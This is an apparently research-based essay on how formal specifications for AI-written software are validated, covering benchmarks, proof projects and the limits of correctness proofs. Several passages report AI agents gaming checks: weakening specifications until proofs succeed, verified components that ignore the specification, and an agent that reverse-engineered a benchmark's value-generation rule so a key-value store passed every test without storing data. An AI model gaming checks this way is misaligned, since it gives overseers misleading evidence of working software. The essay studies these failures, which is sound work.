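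AI agents that can explore the code themselves have since closed the gap on this benchmark. The article reports that one such agent, Specula, gets full scores for conformance and key properties on all current tasks. The same team built Specula and the benchmark. A full score also covers only behaviour that appears in the recordings. In one run, the recordings never included one of a lock's actions, so the benchmark could not test that part of the model.

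### When the human specification is wrong

All these studies need a standard of correctness, and human experts are less reliable as that standard than one might expect. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model must write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the hidden reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed more than one task.

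Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the tests with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications as wrong. The researchers sent these findings to the benchmark's creators, who reviewed and accepted each one.

Most of the human errors (48 of 80) were slips in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, the writer used "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was needed. For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" would become "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy that when the list is empty. In another 21 references, the writer misinterpreted the English description. Claude made few errors, and almost all of them were about meaning, mostly missing constraints.

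By the agents' own judgement, Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks in at least one of its runs. For 151 of the 157 feasible tasks, it also wrote a program and proved that it met a valid specification Claude had written. These results are impressive, but they have less independent support than the faults found in the reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the benchmark's creators confirmed only the faults. The tasks are also short and come from HumanEval, which has been public for years.

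Claude could prove its specification equivalent to the reference for only 67 tasks. Many of the other references were wrong, but for 13 tasks both the reference and Claude's version were reasonable readings of the English. Asking Claude to write out all the reasonable readings hardly helped, since only 15 of the 290 candidates it wrote for 105 tasks matched a reference. The most common disagreements were about unusual inputs, such as whether a function has to handle an empty list, and a model cannot resolve these with better logic because the English does not specify the answer.

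### Rules that nobody wrote down

Engler, Chen and colleagues showed in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, long before language models, that a tool can infer some of a program's rules from its source code, without anyone writing them down first. They treated code as evidence of what the programmer believed. If one line uses a memory address, the programmer presumably believed that the address was valid. If a later line checks whether the same address is valid, the programmer presumably believed that it might not be. These beliefs conflict, so at least one of the lines is probably a mistake.

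Language models can infer more general rules because they can also read names and documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python code, proposes properties that should always hold, and tests them on automatically generated inputs. The agent found real bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas (Maaz and colleagues, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). The researchers checked the bugs by hand before reporting them, and the packages' developers fixed several. An AI-written property can therefore be useful without being a full specification, as long as someone checks whether a violation is really a bug.

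Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested how well models infer unstated rules. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how a program should work, often without causing a crash that ordinary tools could detect. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, and in some trials they also told it which rule the bug broke (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

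| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| The model writes an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |

Claude found almost every bug once it knew the rule the program was supposed to follow. Working out that rule was the hard part, but newer models are quickly getting better at it. When the models reviewed code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs had been public for up to ten years, so the models might have seen some of them in training. But in separate work, the researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of Linux that checks programs before they run.

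The experiment counted a bug as found if the model's input made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. It assumed that a model that found such an input had also understood the rule. The programs were also mature, so their code contained many clues to their purpose, built up over years of work. A model that writes a specification for a new program has only the user's request and whatever information it has about similar programs.

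### Does a second model add independent evidence?

Another model can check the specification, but how much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written, and it accepted 49 of the 191 (26%) that their tests had shown to be faulty. If a second judge also missed 26% of faulty specifications, independently of the first, the two together would miss about 7% (0.26 × 0.26), but they would still miss 26% if both missed the same ones.

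Real judges fall somewhere in between. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Most of those translations were probably faithful, which would explain much of the agreement. But the researchers warn that different models' errors are correlated and that agreement between models is not independent confirmation. Their strict standard still worked fairly well. An expert reviewed 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found 67 of them faithful.

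*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement in English together with a faulty program. Sometimes the resulting specification allowed the faulty program to pass verification. In these cases, GPT-5.4-mini's specification had followed the program's mistake more often than it had simply been too weak (17 cases to 12 in one set of problems, and 21 to 13 in another). A model that writes or checks a specification should therefore probably not see the program first.

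A model's objection to a specification can be more useful than its approval, because people can check a counterexample without trusting the model that found it. This is how the benchmark's creators could confirm the faults in CLEVER. On the 81 tasks where Claude's runs had exposed a fault in the benchmark, GPT-5.4 reported that the reference specification was faulty in 76 and Kimi K2.5 in 62. Writing a second specification from the English alone was a much better way to find these faults than writing a program and proving it correct, which exposed only about half of the flawed references. For most of the others, the agents proved that some program met the flawed specification.

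Two models can still make the same wrong guess about what the user wants. If both assume that "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number, their specifications will agree, but both will be wrong for a user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once. A model could instead show the user an input for which the two readings give different outputs, as TiCoder does with candidate programs.

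### The pull towards weaker statements

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover, so the cause may be unclear. A model that can change the specification can often weaken it enough for the proof to succeed.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose 10% of a model's draft specifications are too weak, and the model can prove all of these but only half of the faithful ones. Out of 100 drafts, the verifier will accept 10 weak ones and 45 faithful ones, so weak specifications will make up 18% of the accepted work. The harder the faithful specifications are to prove, the larger this share becomes.

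Several studies found signs of this effect. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent see Lean's error messages, many more of its translations compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test for faithfulness. The student-proof tool removed mistakes in the same way. Vempaty and colleagues report that in an early version of their pipeline, about 27% of the components that passed verification did not refer to the specification. In one, the program set the result to 0, and the postcondition required only that the result not be negative. They caution that they would need the original records to confirm the 27% figure.

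These results show that repeated attempts to satisfy a checker can change what a statement means, but not how much of the problem comes from training that rewards accepted proofs. Cornish and colleagues found that the better specialised translators corrected more false claims. Such training could explain this, but so could training on examples that were nearly all true.

Models can also depart from a reference by writing a stronger specification. In the first CLEVER run, Claude wrote its specifications in a separate step, before it had anything to prove. Where its reading and the reference were both defensible, Claude's was stronger in 15 cases and weaker in one. Under the same arrangement, GPT-5.4's specifications were stronger in four cases and weaker in 12. Fixing the specification before the proof begins prevents a model from weakening it later, but the model may still start with one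 that requires too little.

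## Does validation always require open-ended modelling of users, deployment and purpose?

When two reasonable readings of a request differ on whether a function has to accept an empty list, logic cannot settle which one the user meant. Someone might conclude that validation always comes down to open-ended modelling, which means reasoning about users, deployment and purpose where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. The argument for this has three premises:

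1. A specification is right only relative to what someone wants to happen in the world.
2. No formal text contains that want, so evidence that a specification is right has to come from people or the world.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the facts about people and the world that might matter.

If all three are true, it seems that a specifier must always be ready to look for facts that are on no list.

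Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made an early argument of this kind in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. It opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The system had classified radar reflections from the rising moon as missiles, because its designers had not allowed for them. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

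Smith explains that a program works from a model that includes only some features of the world, but the program's actions affect the world as a whole. A proof compares the program with a specification that also relies on a model. Smith therefore says that a proof establishes relative consistency, not correctness, and that we have no comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

An astronomer would probably have listed the moon if someone had asked what else reflects radar. But it is hard to imagine a specifier writing down in advance that the travel plans of Soviet leaders might matter.

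Zave and Nelson reach a similar view from their experience with formal models. They call a verified statement "garbage" if it is ill-defined or irrelevant in the real world of the system. On this view, a specification can be right or wrong only in relation to a domain. They also say that validation must be at least partly informal, because it has to compare the formal model with ideas in people's heads. The facts are hard to list even when the domain is purely digital, because most new software joins an enormous base of existing code, which they describe as "far too complex to model completely" and partly unknown to the developer.

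### Specifications that answer to another formal text

Some specifications do not seem to depend on what anyone wants to happen in the world. A compiler is correct if the machine code behaves as the source program does, whatever the source program is for. A specification of the greatest common divisor is correct if it matches the textbook definition. When programmers rewrite old code in a new language, they can use the old code as the specification.

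Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this last idea to a whole textbook. Theorem, a company that uses AI for formal verification, translated *Logical Foundations*, an introduction to reasoning about programs, from the proof language Rocq into Lean. Each statement went through four steps:

1. A program reads the Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI model translates the statement into Lean.
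3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The model proves that the two versions are equivalent, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof.

Nobody had to decide what "correct" meant for any of the 1,276 statements. AI models completed 97% of them without help. People solved six very hard ones in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

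Theorem's engineers did have to decide once, for all translations, what counts as acceptable, and the obvious definitions fail. Strict equality would reject good translations, because Rocq treats identical datatype definitions in different files as different. Isomorphism, which requires only a reversible mapping between the two versions, is too loose. Where all proofs of a statement count as the same, any two true statements are isomorphic, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "2 = 2". Theorem therefore chose a definition that also compares how the statements are built up. The engineers had to know what a translation is for to choose this definition, but they needed no knowledge of the textbook's readers.

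Specifications inside a larger proof can also be checked against a formal text. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, in a project with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents wrote a specification for each function, but people do not have to trust most of these specifications. If a mistake in one creates a conflict between parts of the kernel, Rocq will reject the proof of the top-level theorem. That theorem, along with its assumptions, is the main statement that someone has to compare with what people want.

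The usual reply is that a faithful rewrite preserves bugs. Suppose a company's old payroll program rounds overtime down, although the employees' contracts say to round up. A new version that corrected this would fail the proof of equivalence, so any version that passed would still underpay people. Equivalence was the right specification if the company only wanted the same program in a newer language, perhaps because another program already makes up the difference, but not if it wanted its employees to receive the correct pay.

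The first premise is therefore too strong. A specifier can validate the claim "this program does what that one does" without knowing what either program is for. But someone has to know about the contracts to judge whether the new program is also good for the company.

### Standards, tests and existing systems in place of the user

A specifier may also be able to consult a document instead of a user. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression conforms to RFC 1950, a public standard for the format of compressed data. The standard defines the meaning of each part of a compressed file, so the specifier does not have to ask users how the bytes should be arranged.

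However, the standard does not require a compressor to make files smaller, which is the main reason people compress them. A program can conform while storing all data uncompressed. This is reasonable in a standard for letting programs read one another's files, but anyone who uses it as the whole specification of a compressor has to add that the output should usually be smaller than the input, and perhaps how long users will wait for it.

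Stand-ins can also expose mistakes that a proof does not. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. Several defects survived verification, including an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that was correct for only one of the scheme's parameter sets and a transposed key derivation that met every proof obligation. Two copies of a program that make the same mistake in deriving a key can still get the same key and communicate perfectly, so the mistake may appear only when one of them connects to somebody else's program. The remaining checks for such defects are published test cases, trials with other people's software and human review of the specifications.

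An existing program can even be the only definition available. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by the behaviour of CPython, the main program for running Python code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including any odd behaviour. Each copy had to match the real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it.

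Python is not simply whatever CPython does, because by that definition CPython could have no bugs. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Calling a crash a bug requires almost no knowledge of users. A peculiar but harmless result is harder to judge because existing programs may depend on it, as with the quirks of Arm's processors.

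The agents also had to choose what to prove about each copy. At first, Andrews and Zhang asked for at least one property per function. A later review found that fewer than half of the functions it checked had adequate properties. For example, an agent could prove that *if* a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, but a function that always crashes would also satisfy that property. Reviewers now ask whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the property too. They can ask this about any function, but to recognise a broken version they have to know what the function should do.

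The second premise still holds in these cases, but it is weaker than the argument needs. The evidence does come from people, who wrote the standards and test suites and corrected CPython over decades of use, but a specifier can get it second-hand. A specifier who relies on a stand-in has to judge whether it suits the purpose. This can be very easy, as when a new program must exchange messages with existing ones and so has to follow their protocol. It is harder when the stand-in covers only part of what users want.

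### Fixing the conditions of use

Even if nobody can list every fact about the world, engineers can sometimes limit which facts matter by allowing a program to run only under stated conditions and checking that those conditions hold.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) takes this approach to an extreme. The companies Zellic and V12 proved how a small program behaves from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in their test machine, that Linux grants certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The processor matters because glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems, selects different machine code for different processors. On the chosen processor, its routine for comparing two pieces of text had 316 instructions and 45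 jumps. On another, glibc might run a routine that the proof does not cover.

An engineer could easily make the program check the processor and refuse to start on the wrong one. The condition that nothing interferes with the program also fits on one line, but it rules out debuggers, faulty memory chips and anything else that might alter the program as it runs, including causes nobody has thought of. Even a short list of assumptions can therefore contain an open-ended question.

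Familiar kinds of software come with fairly standard questions. For a concurrent queue, which several parts of a program use to pass items to one another, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether a request for memory can fail, which operations happen in a single step, and whether a function that the queue calls can use the queue again before returning. An experienced programmer could put these questions on a checklist, but it is still easy to forget one. For example, the agents that copied Python's JSON text encoder wrongly assumed that requests for memory always succeed.

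The argument also assumes, though none of its three premises says so, that a validator must know *every* fact that matters. Often this is unnecessary, as with the rule that sends a second ambulance when the first does not respond. A monitor can detect a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, but that helps only if the system can then do something safe. An aircraft on a runway in unexpected conditions, for example, cannot simply stop and wait for instructions.

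### Timing leaks

Cryptographic software shows what can happen when specifiers do not know that a condition matters. Suppose a server receives a message with a 16-byte tag that proves who sent it. The specification requires the server to accept the message if and only if the tag equals the correct one. A programmer might compare the two tags byte by byte and stop at the first difference. This program satisfies the specification on every input.

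The comparison takes slightly longer when more of the tag's first bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure this tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one with the slowest response, and does the same for each remaining byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸ (more than 10³⁸) to guess the whole tag at once. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker must repeat each guess many times, but the attack can still be practical.

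The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing could reveal the private keys of widely used systems, including RSA. Specifications that related only inputs and outputs could not exclude such an attack. Users had wanted their keys to stay secret all along, but the specifiers did not know that an outsider could learn something useful by measuring how long a computation took.

Researchers have since turned this fact into a formal requirement. Code is "constant-time" if any two runs that differ only in their secrets follow the same path through the program and use the same memory addresses. This requirement is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) proves that a modified version of CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time. An ordinary proof that a compiler preserves a program's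 results does not guarantee this, because the compiled code can give the same results in a different amount of time.

Even then the list was incomplete. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit the way processors start executing instructions before determining whether they are needed. Code that met the usual constant-time definition could still leak secrets this way. The third premise is right that specifiers could not have known their list was complete. But once someone had discovered a leak, others could write it down and check for it without repeating the discovery. The seL4 developers do this when they state that their proof of confidentiality excludes timing.

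### From sorting to air traffic control

The premises fit some programs much better than others. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, divided programs into three types in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980).

| Type | What makes the program right | Example | What the validator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (specification) | It satisfies a specification that completely defines the problem | Finding the lowest common multiple of two numbers | The mathematical definition |
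| P (problem) | It solves a real problem well enough, usually by approximation | Forecasting the weather | Which approximations people can accept |
| E (embedded) | It serves people well in an activity that it has become part of | Air traffic control | How people work, and how they will work once they have the program |

Sorting a list of numbers is an S-type problem, and its specification needs almost no facts about the world. The specifier of a weather program can state the equations exactly and still be wrong about whether they describe the atmosphere well enough, but users can help check this by comparing the forecasts with the weather.

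The third premise is strongest for E-type programs, because some of the facts do not yet exist when the specifier is writing. Controllers may come to rely on a new tool, invent shortcuts or accept more traffic than before. The London ambulance managers expected their new system to change how crews worked, but they were wrong about what the changes would be. Listing more facts beforehand would not have corrected this, because the changes depended on how people would react to the system.

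Keles makes a related point by comparing software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a simple interface and an exact account of what it should do. A user interface is like the seat, which has guidelines and preferences but no formula. People can state some correct properties of either, but Keles doubts that anyone can define correctness for a whole user interface.

A single system can contain problems of all of Lehman's types. Sorting numbers is S-type, but deciding which aircraft should be at the top of a controller's screen is not, even though a sorting program will put it there. In McCluskey and colleagues' project, by contrast, the question about the rule for vertical separation over the North Atlantic has a yes-or-no answer that experts can look up. Lehman's types are therefore more useful for classifying questions about a specification than for classifying whole systems.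 An air traffic project can settle many of its questions with bounded knowledge and still have some that require observing controllers at work.

### The no-crash proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published the largest test so far of how much a specifier can leave out. They used Claude to prove that 239 small programs, which exercise 123 open-source libraries, never crash under stated conditions.

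The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test calls a library with a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Whoever wrote it had already chosen which functions to call and expected that no input would make them crash. Testing can check this expectation only on the inputs that it tries. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the pipeline turns it into a theorem:

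1. The pipeline compiles the library and the fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple set of instructions.
2. The specification states that this program does not crash on any permitted input.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's small proof checker accepts or rejects it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs use a model in which the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and Linux and the processor behave as described.

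Nobody had to interview a user to obtain this specification, yet it was enough to uncover hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes and that fuzzing would be unlikely to find. One vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Almost everyone who uses such a library would agree this was wrong, whatever they use it for.

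The table compares the guarantee with other things that users of a library are likely to want.

| What a user may want | Do the proofs cover it? |
|---|---|
| The calls in the fuzz test never crash | Yes, on inputs under 64 megabytes in the modelled environment |
| The same calls never crash on a phone or an ordinary PC | Not directly, because these run different machine code |
| The library never crashes when a program calls it in some other way | Only if another verified test makes those calls |
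| The library gives the right answer | Only where the fuzz test contains an assertion that checks it |
| The library responds quickly | No |

The second row affects most users. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, as Leip points out. The verified programs used RISC-V and musl, a simpler library whose routine for comparing text has only 14 instructions. The source code of the 123 libraries is the same on every processor, so the proofs are still good evidence about many bugs. But they do not rule out bugs in glibc or in the compiler on a user's machine.

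*Pre-QED* focuses on the third row. It shows that each proof covers only one way of using a library and can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, if a fuzz test always opens a document, reads it and closes it, a proof about that test doesn't cover a program that closes the same document twice. The researchers developed an automatic procedure for generating broader tests to verify, checked the results by hand, and released them for 29 libraries. These tests cover more uses, but someone who knows how programs call the library still has to look for the uses they miss.

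For the fourth row, a library that returned immediately without doing anything would never crash, but nobody would want it. Anthropic and Theorem anticipated this problem because Claude could edit the code when it found a bug. Their pipeline penalises changes, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every edit for audit. These rules are meant to preserve the library's existing behaviour, which people also want. The theorem about crashes doesn't cover that behaviour, so the existing code has to serve as the reference for it.

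Existing code that gives wrong answers will usually keep giving them, so a proof about crashes can miss the kind of logic bug that Anthropic studied later.

Even the decision to forbid crashes requires some knowledge of purpose. A program that detects corrupt data may do less harm by stopping than by continuing, yet a deliberate stop would count as a failure here if it were a failed assertion. For a library that reads files from strangers, however, avoiding crashes is such a common goal that the decision needs little thought. The no-crash proofs are a counterexample to the claim that *useful* validation always needs open-ended modelling. They avoid the need for it by covering only a small part of what users want from a library.

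A project that makes broader claims has to make more decisions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The properties include forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

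These properties are much closer to why people use Signal than "it never crashes", which would have been far easier to write down. Cryptographers had defined them long before the project began, but someone still had to decide which ones mattered and which parts of the software to include. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's library. Users may also want to hide whom they are talking to, which none of the listed properties guarantees.

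### What each method draws on

Methods for validating a specification differ greatly in how much someone must know about the world to use them, and in whether that person could have listed this knowledge beforehand.

| Method | Knowledge of the world it draws on | Could someone list it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for type errors, contradictions and realisability | What the system can observe and control | Yes |
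| Checks for vacuity and coverage | Whether a situation should arise, and whether an unused freedom matters | Often |
| Proof of equivalence to existing code | Which differences from the original matter | Mostly, and once for each kind of task |
| No-crash proofs from fuzz tests | How programs call the library, and on which machines | Partly |
| Comparison with a standard or an existing system | Whether the stand-in suits the purpose, and which of its quirks are faults | Partly |
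| Scenarios and sanity properties | How the domain can behave, and what its users would find unacceptable | Partly, and each fact is usually short |
| Review and judgements about examples | What the reviewer or user means | Rarely, but they can often supply it when asked |
| Obstacle analysis | What could make a goal fail | Partly, but nobody can be sure the list is complete |
| Interviews, observation and trials | How people work, and what they take for granted | No |
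| Monitoring in use | Which assumptions deserve watching | Partly, and it can reveal failures with unforeseen causes |

The methods near the top need little knowledge because they check for narrow properties. A consistency check cannot reveal that a specification omits timing, nor can a proof of equivalence reveal that the old program underpaid people. Unlike most of the other methods, observation and monitoring can uncover facts that nobody on the project knew. A scenario or a review mostly helps people use what they already know, as when Zave and Nelson realised that a program might stop requesting the lock.

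Validation does not always require open-ended modelling. A specifier can validate a translation against its source, or a no-crash property for a given test, using a short list of facts. Validation does always require some knowledge from outside the formal text, because somebody has to accept that the text says what they mean. But that knowledge might be a single sentence, such as "the new program must do what the old one did".

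A stronger version of the claim also holds. When people rely on a specification for a real-world purpose, somebody has to judge whether its guarantees are enough, without proof that they have considered every relevant fact. Part of that judgement may have taken place years earlier, when engineers wrote a standard or cryptographers defined forward secrecy. How much remains depends on the purpose. A team that adds a verified XML library to a photo viewer may only need to check whether the viewer runs on the same processor and calls the library in the same way. A team building software that reads prescriptions for a hospital also has to find out what happens when the library accepts a file and returns the wrong dose.

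## What is gained when the problem moves from the programmer to the specifier?

A team that builds software for reading prescriptions has to find out how doctors and pharmacists work, whether or not it writes a formal specification. If it doesn't write one, programmers settle many of the questions while coding, and their answers end up scattered through the program. A specifier answers these questions earlier and in a separate text. The questions may be just as hard, but the text may be shorter than the program, and it can state assumptions that a reader can dispute. A single judgement about whether the specification is right can also apply to many programs written to meet it.

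### A shorter text to review

The microkernel seL4 is the usual example. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, give these sizes:

| Text | Lines |
|---|---|
| Program, in C | 8,700 |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Proof, including libraries | about 200,000 |

A reviewer can skip the proof, which took about 20 person-years, because a machine checks it. But the specification is more than half as long as the program. It is easier to review mainly because it leaves out how the kernel does things. For example, the C code that chooses the next task has to maintain queues and priorities, while the 2009 specification allows the kernel to run any task that is ready, or none.

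A specification that covers only one property can be far shorter. The project lean-zip, which Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes, is a compression program written in Lean. Its main theorem says that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

At the other extreme, *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a "chaotic, real-world application", a complete specification is often much harder and longer to write than the program. It gives no figures, but this is plausible for a user interface, where almost every detail matters to somebody. According to Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, engineers seldom verify production software because a formal model has historically cost more to write and maintain than it returned. Cheap AI-written proofs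 remove much of the cost of using a specification, but they don't remove the work of deciding what it should require.

Specifiers can sometimes shorten the review by choosing a better level of description. For example, they can write a class invariant, which is a property that a whole module must always preserve, such as "this list is always in order". Lahiri says that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. But a short specification can still be hard to understand, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed.

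### One judgement for many programs

The clearest figures on reuse come from databases. In *GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had AI agents write database software and prove it correct. They first wrote SQLSpec, a formal definition of what a query in the database language SQL should return, based on the documentation for the PostgreSQL database. An ordinary program then combined SQLSpec with each query to produce the theorem that the agents had to prove. The agents could not edit SQLSpec or the theorem.

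The agents produced verified programs for 28 query templates and a general engine that accepts any query in the supported part of SQL. All of them rely on the same definition, SQLSpec, so someone who confirms that it treats missing values correctly has confirmed this for every program, including any that agents write later. By comparison, Lao and Trummer found wrong answers in 16 of the 28 programs from an earlier AI system that relied on testing.

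A mistake in SQLSpec would affect every program, and comparing the programs with one another would not reveal it. The specification therefore deserves more scrutiny than any single program. Lao and Trummer list further validation of SQLSpec as future work.

Reuse also helps when a program changes. AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the theorem after each change, so nobody had to reread each version to find out whether it could lose data. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

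### Assumptions that people can dispute

Lao and Trummer's running example shows how a specification can make an assumption explicit. A table contains readings that must never be negative, and a query counts the readings above some number k. If k is −5, the program can return the number of rows without looking at any reading. This shortcut is correct only because of the rule against negative readings. A programmer might rely on that rule in ordinary code without mentioning it, but here it is a stated condition of the theorem, so someone who knows the sensors can object that a faulty one sometimes reports −1.

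As with seL4's published list, the benefit is limited to assumptions that somebody has noticed. But a proof makes some assumptions harder to overlook, because the checker will reject a shortcut that depends on an unstated rule about the data. It will not detect a missing rule about something the theorem never mentions, such as how long the query takes.

### Choosing among programs that satisfy the specification

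A programmer with a formal specification still has to choose one program from the many that satisfy it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the problem with sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and let ⟦s⟧ be the set of programs that satisfy the specification s. If s captures everything the user said, they expect that

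U ⊆ ⟦s⟧

A verifier can establish that a program is in ⟦s⟧. The user wants it to be in U, which may be much smaller.

One task was to lock a user's password on a Linux computer. A language model wrote a program that directly edited the file where Linux keeps its passwords. The program worked, but a mistake in that file could do serious damage, and the program also changed the rules for when the password had to be reset. Someone could add a rule against each, but an experienced administrator would have avoided both without being told.

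seL4's specification leaves a similar choice. A kernel that always chose to run nothing would satisfy the 2009 rule about which task to run next. The programmers wrote a useful scheduler because they knew what a kernel is for.

The database project shows how much work such choices can require. Lao and Trummer's agents first optimised their programs for one database. All the programs were provably correct on every valid database, but some became extremely slow when the data changed. The programs were very slow in 79% of runs on databases that the agents built to expose these weaknesses, and in 24% of runs on 29 other databases that the researchers created independently.

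To fix this, the agents had to consider how real data changes. Tables grow, people delete rows, and some values become more common. The agents also had to ignore cases that the specification allows but that nobody expects, such as a discount of −1,000,000,000,000. They made these judgements about deployment after the specification was finished. The improved programs had the lowest total time of the systems compared on both sets of databases.

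A specifier could instead add a time limit to the specification. But somebody would then have to choose the limit, the hardware and the range of realistic data, so the specifier would have more to model. Whether this is better depends on who knows more about the data and whether anyone will review their choices.

### Specifications that change during programming

So far, we have assumed that the specifier finishes before the programmer begins. Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that this is unrealistic. They observed that in practice developers knowingly change the specification in many of the steps towards a program, whereas in the standard account each step narrows the set of behaviours that the specification allows.

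The first of their two reasons is that the available technology may not be able to do what the specifier asked for. Their main example is a machine that sorts packages, which slide down pipes and through switches into bins. The obvious requirement is that every package reaches its own bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and two may end up so close together that a switch has no time to move between them. The specification then has to allow for packages in the wrong bin and state what should happen to them.

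Programming can also reveal something better than what the specifier asked for. For example, a programmer adding a search command to a text editor may find an existing search routine that accepts wildcards (symbols that stand for any text), and the specifier may then decide to offer them.

seL4's development fits this account. Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, and about 200 to a more detailed one, while they proved that the two agreed. Around half the changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

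The same thing happens with AI programmers. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, asked agents to build key-value stores, which are simple databases that store and retrieve values by key. One specification set a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The agent's first working program used all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. They added a line about headroom, and the next program left about 15% free.

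Swartout and Balzer's argument is a strong objection to a specifier who writes a document and leaves, but a weaker one to formal specification, because specifiers can revise a formal text and recheck the program against it. Revision is also much cheaper than it was in 1982. Liu and colleagues report a median cost of $63 to build a complete store, so a specifier can afford to learn from several failed programs. But the specifier has to stay involved and notice when a program passes the check and still isn't what people want.

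### The database that stopped storing data

In Liu and colleagues' best-known example, their agent made a key-value store roughly six times faster after about 12 rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that retrieves values.

The benchmark had generated each test value from its key and a small seed using a fixed rule, which the agent worked out. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark read that key. The recomputed values matched the ones the benchmark had saved, so the program passed every correctness check, even though it would have been useless to anyone with their own data.

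In a later paper, *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, several of the same researchers identify two gaps in this case (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The requirement gap was that nobody had stated that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and the model gap was that real values do not follow the benchmark's rule. The researchers add that a proof would not have closed either gap.

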